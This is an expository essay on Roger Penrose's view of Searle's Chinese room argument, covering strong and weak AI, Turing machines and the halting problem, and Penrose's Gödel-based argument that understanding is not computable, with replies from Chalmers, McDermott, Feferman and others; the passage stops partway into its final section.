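# Penrose on Searle's Chinese room: why computers would lack understanding

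## Searle's argument, computability and where Penrose differs

The Chinese room is a thought experiment about whether a computer understands anything just because it runs the right program. The American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025) published it in 1980 and argued that the computer does not, because a person could follow a program's rules for handling Chinese symbols and give good Chinese answers without understanding a word of Chinese. Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist at Oxford, agrees that running a program does not produce understanding. But he also holds that conscious understanding does things no computer could even simulate, a claim Searle rejected.

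Penrose set out this view in two texts. *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) covers computing, the foundations of mathematics, physics and the brain, and discusses Searle's room in its opening chapter. "Consciousness, Computation, and the Chinese Room" is a chapter in *Views into the Chinese Room* (2002), a collection that John Preston and Mark Bishop edited for the thought experiment's twenty-first anniversary. *Output*, Anthony Freeman's 2003 review of the collection in Times Higher Education, notes that Penrose's chapter is partly reprinted material and that he used it to answer criticisms from Searle. Between the two texts, Penrose published *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), which Searle reviewed at length and unfavourably.

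### The room and its target

Searle had in mind a program that Roger Schank and Robert Abelson developed in the 1970s to answer questions about short stories, many of them set in restaurants. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, gives two examples. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. In the other, the hamburger pleases him and he leaves a large tip. When asked whether the man ate the hamburger, people say no for the first story and yes for the second, although neither story mentions eating. Schank's program could also give these answers, because it held a "script", a stored representation of what people know about restaurants.

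Some researchers concluded from such performances that the machine literally understood the story and that its program explained how people understand stories. Searle called this position strong AI. In its general form, it is the view that running the right program is enough for a mind with real understanding.

Searle tested a theory of the mind by asking what it would be like if his own mind worked as the theory says. He imagined himself locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing, which to him is just squiggles. He then receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching it to the first, and later a third batch, with more rules for choosing which symbols to pass back out. The rules identify the symbols by shape alone. The people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story, the third questions, the English rules the program and the symbols he passes back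 answers, but Searle knows none of this. Each part of Schank's set-up has a counterpart in the room, with Searle in place of the computer. Eventually he becomes so good at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.

In the original version, the people outside also send in stories and questions in English, which Searle answers in the ordinary way. Judged from outside, his English and Chinese answers are equally good, but he understands only the English, even though he has everything a program could give him for the Chinese. He concludes that Schank's computer understands nothing either, because it has nothing that he lacks. He is more careful about the second claim, that the program explains human understanding. He says only that nobody has given the slightest reason to believe it, not that he has refuted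 it.

Critics had already told Searle that understanding comes in kinds and degrees. He agreed that he understands English well, French less well, German even less, and Chinese not at all. But his argument depends only on clear cases where understanding is present or absent, and he held that a computer, like his car and his adding machine, understands nothing.

Searle also said that his reasoning did not depend on the details of Schank's program and would apply to any computer simulation of mental life. This is a big jump from a modest program about restaurants to every program anyone could write, and Penrose is among those who hesitate to make it.

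### From symbols to meaning

Behind the story is a short argument about syntax and semantics. Syntax is the form of symbols and the rules for handling them; semantics is what the symbols mean. Writing in The New York Review of Books in November 1995, Searle laid the argument out in three steps:

1. A program consists entirely of syntax.
2. A mind also has semantics, because its thoughts mean something.
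3. Having the syntax does not amount to having the semantics, and does not guarantee it.

Therefore, he concluded, programs are not minds. The first step follows from his view of a computer as a device that manipulates 0s and 1s (or any other marks) according to their form. The second rests on the everyday experience that someone who thinks in English knows what the words mean. The argument depends mostly on the third. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* explains that the room is usually read as support for this step, since Searle has all the syntax in the room but still lacks the meaning.

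"Programs are not minds" states the conclusion loosely, because it can suggest that nothing that runs a program could have a mind, which Searle did not believe. In a reply to the biologist John Maynard Smith, also in The New York Review of Books, he wrote that he had shown that implementing a program does not by itself guarantee any mental contents, and he denied having shown that a computer cannot be conscious. In the 1980 paper, he says that a machine could obviously think, because human beings are such machines. He even allows that a digital computer could think, in the thin sense that people can think and one can describe them as carrying out any number of programs. But he denies that anything understands *solely* because it runs the right program. In his view, brains produce understanding through their biology, and some other chemistry might do it too, in Martians for example.

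The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* also gives a more compact version of the argument. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system running it comes to understand Chinese. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese. So strong AI is false. This version makes it easier to see that a critic can agree that the person in the room doesn't understand Chinese and still ask whether the running program has produced understanding somewhere else. Much of the later debate is about that possibility.

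### Weak AI, and what a computer can do

Searle contrasted strong AI with weak AI, and what he meant by weak AI shifted a little over the years. In 1980 it was mainly the view that computers are powerful tools for studying the mind, because they let researchers state hypotheses precisely and test them. By 1995 he emphasized that a computer can simulate a mind, much as it can simulate the weather or the flow of money in an economy, whether or not the simulation has a mind. The later sense is the one that matters for Penrose. In 1980 Searle had no objection to weak AI "at least as far as this article is concerned", but he later wrote in The New York Review of Books, "I reject Strong AI but accept Weak AI." He added that Penrose rejects even weak AI.

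Searle's argument sets no limit on what a computer can do. If anything, it depends on the computer succeeding, because the room is only interesting if the Chinese answers are as good as a native speaker's. A more capable program is therefore no evidence against him.

Searle applied the same argument to simulations of the brain. Some researchers had suggested a program that would simulate each firing at the synapses of a Chinese speaker who is reading a story. Searle imagined that the person in the room, instead of handling symbols, follows written instructions to turn the taps on a system of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. The system produces answers in Chinese. Even if it copies the formal pattern of the firings exactly, Searle denies that the person or the pipes understand Chinese. He says the pipes lack the brain's power to cause mental states. He later argued that simulating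 a mental state doesn't produce one, just as simulating an explosion doesn't cause an explosion.

### Algorithms and Turing machines

Anyone who wants to deny weak AI needs a precise account of what computers cannot do, and mathematicians produced one in the 1930s. It starts from the algorithm, a finite set of exact instructions that a person or machine can follow step by step without insight. Long division and Searle's rulebook are both algorithms.

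Alan Turing made the idea exact by describing an imaginary device. Penrose (1990), summarizing his book in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, describes a version that works along a tape of squares, each blank (0) or marked (1). The tape can be as long as the job requires, but only a finite part of it is marked at the start. The device has a finite number of internal states. It reads one square at a time, and a fixed, finite list of instructions determines its next step from its current state and the symbol on the square. It keeps or changes the symbol, moves one square left or right, and either enters its next state or halts.

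A machine that adds one to a row of marks needs only one state and two instructions: on a marked square, leave the mark and move right; on a blank square, write a mark and halt. If it starts at the left end of a row of five marks, it moves right to the first blank square, writes a sixth mark and halts.

Nobody has found an algorithm that a Turing machine can't carry out, even though the machine is simple. The Church–Turing thesis, named after Turing and the logician Alonzo Church, is the claim that a Turing machine can carry out any computational process on finite, discrete quantities. It is a thesis rather than a theorem because it ties an informal idea to a formal one, but the support for it is strong. Church, Kurt Gödel, Emil Post and others proposed their own definitions of computability at around the same time, and all of them proved equivalent to Turing's, though some looked nothing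 like it. Something is therefore called computable if a Turing machine can work it out, and non-computable otherwise.

Turing also showed that a single machine, the universal Turing machine, can imitate any other Turing machine if its tape begins with that machine's code number. Modern general-purpose computers are in effect universal machines. Faster chips or parallel processors change how long a computation takes, but not what can be computed. Penrose sees this as part of the appeal of strong AI, because if any general-purpose computer can run any program, it is tempting to think that the hardware does not matter and that the program makes the mind.

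### Searches that stop and searches that never do

Searle's 1995 review uses two searches to show that some computations finish and others never do. If a computer goes through the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on until it finds one larger than 8, it stops at 9. If it searches for an odd number that is the sum of two even numbers, it never stops, because there is no such number.

No one could tell just by watching the second search that it is endless, because a search that has failed a billion times may still succeed on the next try. People know that this one will never succeed because they can prove that the sum of two even numbers is always even. Two even numbers have the form 2*a* and 2*b*, so their sum is 2(*a* + *b*), which is a multiple of 2.

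Turing proved that no single algorithm can settle every case of this kind. Such an algorithm would have to determine, for any Turing machine and any starting tape, whether the machine will ever halt. This is known as the halting problem.

Turing showed that no single method can decide, for every search, whether it halts. Penrose points out that this does not identify any particular search for which the question is impossible to decide. For any given search, either an algorithm that just says "yes, it halts" or one that just says "no" is right, and the difficulty is knowing which. If a search does halt, running it for long enough will show that it does. The difficulty lies with searches that never halt, and Penrose's argument that understanding is not computable is about those.

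### Exact laws without an algorithm

Penrose argues that something can be governed by exact mathematical laws and still not be computable, even in principle, and he is right about the mathematics.

Penrose (1996), in *Consciousness Involves Noncomputable Ingredients*, describes a toy universe that is deterministic but not computable. It is based on polynomial equations, some of which have solutions in whole numbers, as *x*² + *y*² = *z*² does (3, 4 and 5), and some of which do not, such as 2*x* = 2*y* + 1. In 1900 David Hilbert asked for a general method of telling which are which, and Yuri Matiyasevich later proved that no algorithm can do it. In Penrose's universe, which changes once a second, all the equations are numbered, and the universe turns red in second *n* if equation *n* has a whole-number solution and blue if it does not. Its whole future is fixed, but no computer could predict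 the colour for every second, because a program that did so would be the method that Matiyasevich showed to be impossible.

Such a universe is neither random nor chaotic, where "chaotic" has its technical meaning that a tiny change at the start leads to an enormous difference later. Chaotic systems are hard to predict in practice, but Penrose considers them normally computable in principle, and so of no use to a brain that has to do something non-computable.

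He does not claim that the real universe works like the toy one. He looks for the non-computable behaviour he needs in a future theory of how the quantum behaviour of very small things gives way to the behaviour of everyday objects, rather than in established physics. He guesses that Newton's mechanics is computable, at least with reasonable forces and starting conditions, and says that quantum computers perform no non-computable operations. Others have worked on the mathematics of the idea. *Strong Determinism vs. Computability* (1995), which starts from a passage by Penrose, set out to give new examples of uncomputable physical laws.

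### Three positions

Penrose contrasts his view with both strong AI and Searle's position. Two questions are enough to distinguish the three.

| Position | Does running the right program produce consciousness? | Can a computer simulate what a conscious brain does? |
|---|---|---|
| Strong AI | Yes | Yes, since the brain's action is itself a computation |
| Searle | No | Yes, in principle |
| Penrose | No | No, since some of it is non-computable |

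Penrose's second "no" applies only to the actions of consciousness. He accepts that a computer could do a lot of what the brain does. His answer is still riskier than Searle's, because it implies limits on what machines will be able to do, and Searle's argument doesn't depend on any such prediction. In 1990 Penrose guessed that no computer of the present kind would properly pass the Turing test, in which a questioner tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone, at least in the foreseeable future, though he admitted to being vague about "properly".

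Searle's "yes" in the last column also assumes that the brain's physical processes are computable. The Church–Turing thesis is about procedures and does not imply that every physical process is computable. That requires the much stronger physical Church–Turing thesis, which says that a Turing machine could in principle simulate any physical system as accurately as one likes, given the system's starting conditions and the laws of physics. Anyone who accepts this thesis and takes the brain to be a physical system has to conclude that a Turing machine can do whatever a brain can. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on how to assess consciousness in AI, calls the physical thesis controversial and treats the computability of the brain's dynamics as an open question.

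According to Penrose, the opposing view is that the brain behaves according to some well-defined mathematical action, so a simulation of it must be possible. The toy universe shows that this does not follow, which leaves room for Penrose's position. But it gives no reason to think that real brains are like the toy universe. Penrose bases that claim on what mathematicians can see to be true.

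## What Penrose accepts in the Chinese room argument

In his 1990 summary of *The Emperor's New Mind*, Penrose called Searle's Chinese room argument "quite persuasive" for fairly simple programs such as Schank's, but "by no means conclusive". Twelve years later he went further and concluded that it refutes strong AI.

### The verdict of 1990

One of Penrose's early doubts about the argument is about scale. A program that answers a few questions about restaurants is tiny compared with any program that would produce consciousness if strong AI is true. Consciousness may need some critical amount of complication. If so, the person in the room could be right that nothing understands the restaurant stories, but that would not show whether the larger program understands anything. Penrose does not say how much complication would be enough or why it should produce consciousness, but he can question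 Searle's generalization to every possible program without knowing either.

Penrose's other doubt applies to any program, simple or complicated. He says that if running an algorithm produces some kind of awareness, it is "not a logical necessity" that this should "impinge upon the awareness of a person carrying out the algorithm". This doubt is more serious, because Searle's only evidence that nothing in the room understands Chinese is that he himself doesn't.

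Penrose also trusts conversation more than Searle does. For Searle, perfect Chinese answers are no evidence of understanding if a program produces them. Penrose thinks of mental qualities as objective physical attributes that a thing either has or lacks, and he compares the questioner in a Turing test to an astronomer trying to find the mass of a distant star. Questioning is indirect, but nobody has a better method yet. A good theory of consciousness might provide one, much as Einstein's theory would let an astronomer calculate the star's mass from accurate observations of a planet in close orbit around it. Until then, Penrose considers the case for treating a passed test as a valid sign of understanding "fairly strong", since people normally judge that others are conscious by talking to them. This is consistent with his denial that computers understand, because he doubts that any program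 would properly pass.

### What it takes to run a program

Penrose thinks that strong AI appeals to people partly because a person does not depend on any particular atoms. The body continually replaces its material, and quantum mechanics treats any two particles of the same kind as identical. If someone exchanged all the particles in a man's body for matching particles from the bricks of his house, nothing would have changed. The man differs from his house only in the pattern in which his particles are arranged. This makes it easy to conclude that the pattern is information, and that the same information could exist in another material, such as a computer's memory.

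Penrose asked why a program needs any material at all if the kind of material makes no difference. Running a program normally means moving matter about, step by step, but he wondered whether a printed copy of the instructions would do just as well. If so, even the paper may be unnecessary, because on a Platonic view of mathematics an algorithm exists whether or not anyone writes it down. Yet that kind of existence is timeless, while consciousness goes on in time. Penrose complained that supporters of strong AI had not properly addressed any of these issues.

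Robert Damper (2004), in *The Chinese Room Argument: Dead but Not Yet Buried*, describes the view of the philosopher John Haugeland, who contributed to the 2002 collection. Haugeland holds that nothing is really a program unless something physical can carry it out, and that serious AI is a theory about which causal powers a mind needs. This view at least answers the question about the printed copy, because none of those powers are at work in a sheet of instructions that nobody follows.

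Objects that change over time but nobody would call computers are a harder case. Mark Bishop, one of the collection's editors, argued that over a limited period any open physical system goes through a series of states that match a program's states on one particular run. If running the right program produced consciousness, consciousness would then be everywhere, which Bishop considers absurd. William Rapaport, a computer scientist who reviewed the collection, replied that the match covers only part of what the program does. Unlike the matching object, a program that can hold a conversation would have given different answers to different questions. On this view, running a program requires a physical process that responds to inputs as the program specifies. The person in Searle's room meets that condition, so Penrose's questions, though fair, give no reason to deny that the program is running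 there.

### A second mind in the room

The most common reply to Searle is that the person is only part of a larger system, which also includes the rulebook, the stored data and the scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorize all of it and work outdoors. He would then be the entire system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

The virtual mind reply avoids that answer. On this view, running the program may create an understanding mind distinct from both the person in the room and the whole system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares such a mind to a video game character, who has abilities and a personality that the console lacks. If the reply is right, it makes no difference whether the rules are in a book or in Searle's memory. Marvin Minsky suggested a version of it when Searle's paper first appeared, as did Aaron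 Sloman and Monica Croucher. The doubt about awareness that Penrose raised in 1990 is essentially the same objection.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, read Penrose as simply agreeing with Searle. In a review of *The Emperor's New Mind* for the Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society, McCarthy (1990) answered both of them with the example of a time-shared computer. Such a computer runs many programs with different capabilities, so it is misleading to credit the computer with what one of its programs can do. We seldom need to make this distinction about people, because a human body ordinarily has only one personality. But McCarthy thought that if a man memorized the Chinese rules, we would have to distinguish his personality from the Chinese personality he was running.

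McCarthy's *Notes for Chinese Room symposium* (1990) offers a one-sentence refutation: Searle confuses his own mental qualities with those of another process that he is carrying out. This identifies a gap in Searle's argument but does not refute it, because it assumes that the other process understands Chinese, which Searle denies. McCarthy had a reason for this assumption. In another review he drafted that year, for the magazine *Reason*, he argued that a program can do much the same things with certain facts as a person who understands them (McCarthy, 1990). Searle would reply that similar performance is irrelevant to whether the program understands.

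The philosopher David Cole tried to show that if anything in the room understands Chinese, it is not Searle. If people outside ask in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the answers will not be about Searle, and his beliefs and memories play no part in producing them. Cole then imagines one program that answers questions in both Chinese and Korean. The answers in each language indicate a different set of memories and no knowledge of the other language. No single mind could fit both descriptions, so the answers would point to two minds, neither of which could be identical with Searle or with the system as a whole.

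Cole's argument shows only that Searle's failure to understand Chinese is no evidence against the program creating understanding. It does not show that the program creates any. David Chalmers reached a similar view in 1996. He treated the operator as a mere causal helper, a "demon" whose own consciousness is irrelevant to the rest of the system, and suggested that the room might contain "two mental systems realized within the same physical space". The reviewer of his book for Times Higher Education sided with Searle about the room, but accepted Chalmers's argument that a robot with silicon chips wired exactly like Chalmers's neurons would have the same experiences as Chalmers.

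### A room the size of India

In a 2002 chapter, Penrose argues against the virtual mind reply by imagining a bigger room, in which a crowd acts as the computer. Earlier thought experiments had also used crowds this way. In a 1961 story by Anatoly Mickevich, 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium pass binary numbers to one another for four hours, and learn the next day that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. In 1978, Ned Block imagined the people of China phoning one another in the pattern in which neurons fire.

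The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in Penrose's version, the room is the size of India and Indians do the processing. Penrose finds it very implausible that "some kind of disembodied 'understanding'" goes along with carrying out the algorithm but "does not impinge in any way" on the consciousness of the person doing it.

Penrose had also used the word "impinge" about this possibility in 1990. He said then that logic did not rule it out, and he now says that it is very implausible. These claims are consistent, just as it is logically possible but very implausible that every coin tossed in India tomorrow will land heads. However, he went from calling the argument "by no means conclusive" to treating it as a refutation, and the justification for that change has to come from the enlarged room.

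Replacing the one man with a whole country of workers doesn't answer Penrose's doubt about scale. It makes an immensely complicated program easier to picture, whereas one man with a rulebook suggests a simple one. But extra workers, like extra processors, only save time. If the one-man room doesn't settle what a very complicated program would produce, the larger room doesn't either.

The enlargement weakens the argument about awareness. In Searle's version, one man carries out the whole program and can report that he still understands no Chinese. In the India version, each worker does a small part of the job, and no worker would expect to follow the conversation even if something else did. Jack Copeland, writing in the same collection about a gymful of people who simulate a brain, called the fallacy of moving from part to whole "even more glaring here than in the original version". He argues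 that knowing no individual in the crowd understands Chinese leaves open whether the crowd does.

Copeland compares the room to an organization, which may have plenty of taxable assets in Japan while its clerk has none. Damper objects that company law creates such organizations so that they can hold assets, and that nothing similar is true of the room. The comparison is therefore poor, but the logical point does not depend on it.

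Another chapter in the collection has slaves carry out the program, and Rapaport considers what follows if Chinese is being understood there. Either the system as a whole understands it, or there is understanding without anything that understands. Penrose's word "disembodied" fits the second possibility but is a strange word for the first, in which the understanding belongs to a system made of millions of people.

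Penrose could answer that he is judging what is believable, not deducing anything. Cole tests this kind of judgement by imagining that each of his neurons is conscious, and aware of being doused with neurotransmitters and of squirting them at its neighbours. The neurons would find it implausible that their joint activity produced someone who understands English, and they would be wrong. A worker in the India-sized room is in much the same position. People already know that brains produce understanding, but nobody knows whether crowds that follow rules do, so the thought experiment gives no reason to think that the crowd understands Chinese. It does show that the oddness of the idea is only weak evidence against it.

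The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who defends Searle, calls such replies ad hoc and thinks that the memorized version of the room defeats them, but he allows that they show the argument is not a proof. Shaffer (2009) goes further in *A Logical Hole in the Chinese Room*, arguing that Searle relies on a very strong claim about what is possible, which is unproved and highly questionable. On that view, one possible case in which complicated symbol handling gives rise to understanding is enough to block the argument. Blocking it would not establish strong AI, but would leave the Chinese room about where Penrose left it in 1990, as a persuasive but inconclusive argument.

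The India-sized room is even harder for Penrose to use because he treats conversation as evidence of understanding. If the room's answers could pass a thorough Turing test, then by his 1990 standard he would have a fairly strong sign that something there understood Chinese, and it would not be any of the workers. He can avoid this conclusion by denying that any such room could pass, but that denial depends on his argument that understanding is not computable, and if that argument succeeds, he has little need for the room.

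### An experiment with letters

The psychologist Christian Kaernbach tried to test the virtual mind reply on people and got a negative result, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. His experiment, reported in 2005, used a finite field, a small number system with its own rules of arithmetic. He replaced the numbers with letters so that participants could learn the rules without knowing what they were about. On a clock with five hours, for example, 3 + 4 = 2. Someone who has learned only that C and D give B knows the syntax of that sum but not its meaning.

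Participants first worked from a table of rules and later from memory, much as Searle had offered to do with his rulebook. They mastered the rules but did not report knowing what the letters meant. To test whether they had this knowledge without being aware of it, Kaernbach compared their pattern of reaction times with that of a group who had been told the meaning. The patterns were quite similar, but he could explain this by memory load and by response priming, in which one item prepares the reaction to the next. Both effects come from handling the symbols, so he found no sign of hidden understanding.

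Supporters of the virtual mind reply can accept all of this. They expect a second mind to arise from a program that can discuss what it had for breakfast and what its opinions are, which a short table of letters cannot do. Penrose's earlier doubt about scale applies at least as strongly here as it did to Schank's restaurant program.

### Which strong AI?

Sloman (1992), who had helped to start the virtual mind reply, distinguishes eight versions of strong AI in *The emperor's real mind*, a review of Penrose's book. He thinks the versions that Penrose and Searle attack are too strong to be worth defending or attacking, though he finds the weaker ones problematic too. McCarthy wrote more bluntly that Searle had invented strong AI in order to refute it.

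This is a little unfair to Searle, since Schank had written that his program understood stories. The strong view also has serious defenders, such as Chalmers with his argument about silicon chips.

Sloman is more convincing about what both men leave out. He holds that a thing is intelligent because of how it does things, so its architecture, the way its parts are organized and work together, matters more than the idea of an algorithm. Searle says almost nothing about architecture in his story. Georges Rey, another contributor to the 2002 collection, thought a serious version of the room would need several rulebooks for different mental abilities, links between the Chinese characters and the rest of a normal speaker's mental life, and probably more than one person following the rulebooks at the same time. Damper thinks the debate never ends because readers fill gaps like these differently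 and then disagree about what would count as a decisive objection.

This criticism is a weaker objection to Penrose than to Searle. Everything an architecture does is computable if an ordinary computer can run it. If Penrose's argument that understanding is not computable succeeds, it therefore applies to Sloman's architectures as well as to Searle's rulebook.

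## Penrose's argument that understanding is not computable

Penrose's case against weak AI begins with a theorem that nobody in the debate disputes. By this theorem, any reliable procedure for identifying computations that never stop will miss at least one. Penrose adds that people can see that the missed computation never stops, and he infers that no algorithm captures human mathematical understanding. Philosophers call this the Gödel argument because the theorem is a version of one that Kurt Gödel published in 1931.

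### The computation that a sound procedure misses

All programs that take a single whole number as input can be put in a numbered list. *C*ₘ(*n*) is the computation that program number *m* performs on the number *n*.

Now suppose that someone has a procedure, *A*, for showing that computations never stop. *A* takes two numbers, *m* and *n*, and stops if it establishes that *C*ₘ(*n*) never stops. Otherwise *A* may run forever. For example, *A* might go through every possible proof from some list of axioms until it reaches a proof that *C*ₘ(*n*) never stops. The only requirement is that *A* is sound, meaning that if *A*(*m*, *n*) stops, then *C*ₘ(*n*) runs forever.

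The proof takes four steps:

1. Consider only the cases in which the two numbers are the same. *A*(*n*, *n*) works on whether program *n* ever stops when it starts from its own number.
2. *A*(*n*, *n*) depends on just one number, so it is the work of some program on the list. Call that program's number *k*. For every *n*, *A*(*n*, *n*) and *C*ₖ(*n*) are the same computation.
3. Let *n* be *k*. Then *A*(*k*, *k*) and *C*ₖ(*k*) are the same computation.
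4. Suppose that this computation stops. Then *A*(*k*, *k*) has stopped, and because *A* is sound, *C*ₖ(*k*) never stops. But they are the same computation, so it would both stop and never stop. It therefore never stops.

*C*ₖ(*k*) runs forever, but *A* can't establish this, because *A* would have to stop to do so. Yet anyone who knows that *A* is sound can follow the four steps and learn that *C*ₖ(*k*) never stops. Adding this fact to *A* produces a new procedure that fails in the same way for its own value of *k*.

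The logician Solomon Feferman (1995), in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, found no fault with the theorem but identified several errors in Penrose's discussion of related results in *Shadows of the Mind*. Penrose had used "sound" in two senses and credited one of Gödel's results to another logician. He had also wrongly treated the claim that a system has a technical property called omega-consistency as a claim that some computation never stops. Feferman didn't think these errors alone undermined Penrose's case, and Penrose accepted the corrections. Feferman's larger complaint was that the argument achieves little. He already thought a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, and the Gödel argument did not strengthen that conviction.

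### What the theorem says about mathematicians

Suppose that mathematicians decide what is true by following *A*, and that they know *A* is sound, meaning that it never gives a false answer. They then know that *C*ₖ(*k*) never stops. *A* cannot establish this, so they can't just be following *A*. Penrose concludes that mathematicians do not find out what is true by using a knowably sound algorithm, one that people could know is sound. Penrose (1996), replying to nine critics of *Shadows of the Mind*, was struck that none disputed this conclusion.

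They could accept it, because it leaves open that mathematicians use an algorithm that is unsound, or one that is sound although nobody can know it. The theorem also gives people less of an advantage than it seems to. A computer can find *k* mechanically once it has *A*, but knowing that *A* is sound might require insight. *A short note on the significance of the Penrose-halting theorem* (2025) argues that Penrose's comparison is unfair because the person starts out knowing that the procedure is sound, while the machine gets only a number. On equal terms, both would have to work out whether the procedure is sound. No algorithm can do this in every case, and assuming that people can would be assuming what Penrose set out to prove.

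### An algorithm too complicated to recognize

In *The Emperor's New Mind*, Penrose considered whether mathematicians might follow a sound algorithm that is too complicated for anyone to recognize as sound. He rejected the idea because mathematicians accept a proof when they can reduce each step to something simple and obvious, and do not "bow down to the authority of some obscure rules". In *An undefended flank*, a 1990 commentary on the book, the philosopher Jeremy Butterfield replied that this doesn't follow, because proofs can meet rigorous standards even if the process that produces them is too complicated to survey. Native speakers can likewise tell at once that a sentence is grammatical without knowing how their brains do it.

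Chalmers (1995) developed the objection in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*. Penrose had pictured the algorithm as a set of axioms and rules that a mathematician could check one at a time. But the algorithm might be a simulation of a whole brain, which takes in a statement and eventually answers yes or no. Logicians can convert such a program into axioms and rules, but the rules may turn out about as complicated as the program, and no easier to check. It would not help Penrose if scientists discovered the program by scanning a brain. The scan would bring in information from outside the program, and no contradiction arises when a system learns from outside that it is consistent.

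Gödel himself concluded only that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or some problems about whole-number equations are absolutely unsolvable. He allowed that people might find a machine that matched their mathematical understanding but be unable to see that it was sound. Penrose agrees that such a machine is logically possible but calls it "very far-fetched".

One of his reasons concerns evolution. The algorithm would have to deal correctly with problems far beyond the standard axioms of set theory, yet such problems did not affect our remote ancestors' survival. Penrose thinks that natural selection instead favoured a general quality of understanding, which people later applied to mathematics. In *Can computers become conscious?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that Penrose suggested at a 2016 symposium dropping Gödel's theorem and relying on the evolutionary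 argument. Aaronson answered that claims that something could not have evolved have a poor record in biology. A more direct problem is that a general capacity for reasoning could itself be an algorithm. Penrose excludes this only by maintaining that understanding is not algorithmic, which is the point at issue.

His other reason concerns a robot that can do mathematics. Its finished program might be unfathomable, but people could know the methods that produced it, such as neural networks, genetic algorithms and random inputs. Penrose argues that people could use these methods to construct a formal system, a set of axioms and rules, that covers everything the robot regards as beyond doubt. But people can know how to produce a system without knowing that it is sound. Engineers know how they train a neural network and can inspect every number in it, yet they can't tell from this that its mathematical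 answers are always true.

### Trusting one's own reasoning

One of Penrose's arguments is meant to work even if nobody can see that the algorithm is sound by examining it. Suppose that a formal system *F* contains every method of proof available to humans, or, in Penrose's shorthand, "I am *F*". Mathematicians trust their methods of proof. So if I am *F*, then *F* is sound, and so is *F*′, the system formed by adding "I am *F*" to *F*. By Gödel's theorem, there is a truth that *F*′ cannot prove. But I have just derived that truth from the assumption that I am *F*, which is the kind of reasoning *F*′ is supposed to contain. Penrose concludes that I am not *F*, whatever *F* is.

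Chalmers thought this argument much better than the earlier one, and complained that Penrose had buried it so deeply that most commentators missed it. He traced the contradiction to a different assumption, that we know beyond doubt that our own reasoning is consistent. A reasoner with this confidence contradicts herself when she considers the sentence "I do not believe this sentence". If she believes it, she has made a mistake. She is certain that she makes no such mistakes, so she concludes that she does not believe it. That is what the sentence says, so now she believes it. The contradiction arises whether or not the reasoner is a computer, so it can't be evidence against computers in particular. Chalmers concluded that we may be sound, but we cannot know it beyond doubt.

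Penrose replied that a reasoner can safely trust itself if it makes claims only about whether particular computations stop. The troublesome sentence is not such a claim. As an example, he described a reasoner that always answers these questions correctly. It would need what Turing called an oracle, an imagined source of answers that no Turing machine can compute. The example shows that self-trust need not lead to contradiction, but it is less clear that Penrose's argument works under this restriction. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, found that the argument needs "type-free" notions of truth and provability, which can apply to statements that are themselves about truth and provability. He identified a natural formal system with such notions and proved Gödel's either-or conclusion in it.

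### Mathematicians make mistakes

Chalmers was willing to grant that human mathematics is sound at bottom, but Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, was not. In *Penrose is Wrong* (1995), he agreed that mathematicians don't use a knowably sound algorithm, but found this "a bit anticlimactic" because they obviously make mistakes. For example, Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that four colours are enough for any map, and no one published the flaw in it for eleven years.

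McDermott added that programs are not automatically sound. Someone could write one that responds to any statement P by printing "P and not-P". The computer would follow exact rules and never be in two states at once, but its output would be contradictory. In the same way, an algorithm could do mathematics as well as people do and be just as fallible.

Penrose answers that mathematicians can correct their errors. He is concerned with what they could establish in principle, and he says that they can normally tell whether an argument is right, given enough time. He admits that it may seem "not unreasonable" to think that mathematicians are computational beings striving for an ideal beyond computation, but he asks how such beings could have any access to that ideal.

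A very simple program partly answers Penrose. It starts by answering "this never stops" for every computation, then runs the computation and changes its answer if the computation stops. It changes each answer at most once and always settles on the right one, even though no algorithm can announce the right answer in every case. But the program has no general way to tell when an answer is final. Penrose thinks that mathematicians can do this in principle, but in the eleven years before the error in Kempe's proof was found, its readers could have thought they had done so too.

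Aaronson applies a similar idea to the question of which axioms are consistent. He is very confident that the standard axioms of arithmetic are, but he doesn't know whether one much stronger system of set theory is consistent. He makes these judgements by trial and error, and Gödel's theorem does not prevent a program from doing the same. In another 1990 commentary, *Computing the thinkable*, Chalmers had made the related suggestion that people can "see" that a Gödel sentence is true because they have a built-in faith that their mathematics is consistent, and that programmers could build the same faith into a machine.

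### Using a second formal system

Rapaport made a different objection to Penrose's chapter in his review of the 2002 collection. He argued that a person or a computer could use two formal systems, one for proving statements and one for determining whether they are true. Both would only manipulate symbols, but the truth system could determine that a statement is true when the proof system cannot prove it. In the example of *A* and *C*ₖ(*k*), a second program could contain the statement that *A* is sound, follow the four steps and report that *C*ₖ(*k*) never stops.

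This shows that a computer can also step outside a formal system, but doing so doesn't get it past the theorem. A computer that uses both systems is running one larger program, and if that program is sound, the proof applies to it too. There is a new number *k*, and a new computation that never stops, although the combined program can't establish this. A third system could establish it, and so on. Feferman confirmed Penrose's point that no algorithm fixed in advance can organize all the possible extensions.

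Penrose's argument works, though, only if people can keep making extensions where every algorithm fails. Chalmers argued in 1990 that they cannot, because the extensions become too complicated for finite creatures just as they do for machines. To go further at each stage, a person has to know that the combined program is sound, and this becomes harder as the program grows. Rapaport's objection therefore doesn't refute the Gödel argument by itself, but it shows how much Penrose depends on the assumption that people can recognize soundness without limit.

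### From mathematics to all awareness

In the 2002 chapter, as Rapaport quotes it, Penrose further concludes from the Gödel argument that "non-computational physical actions" must underlie the brain processes that control mathematical thought, and must also underlie awareness.

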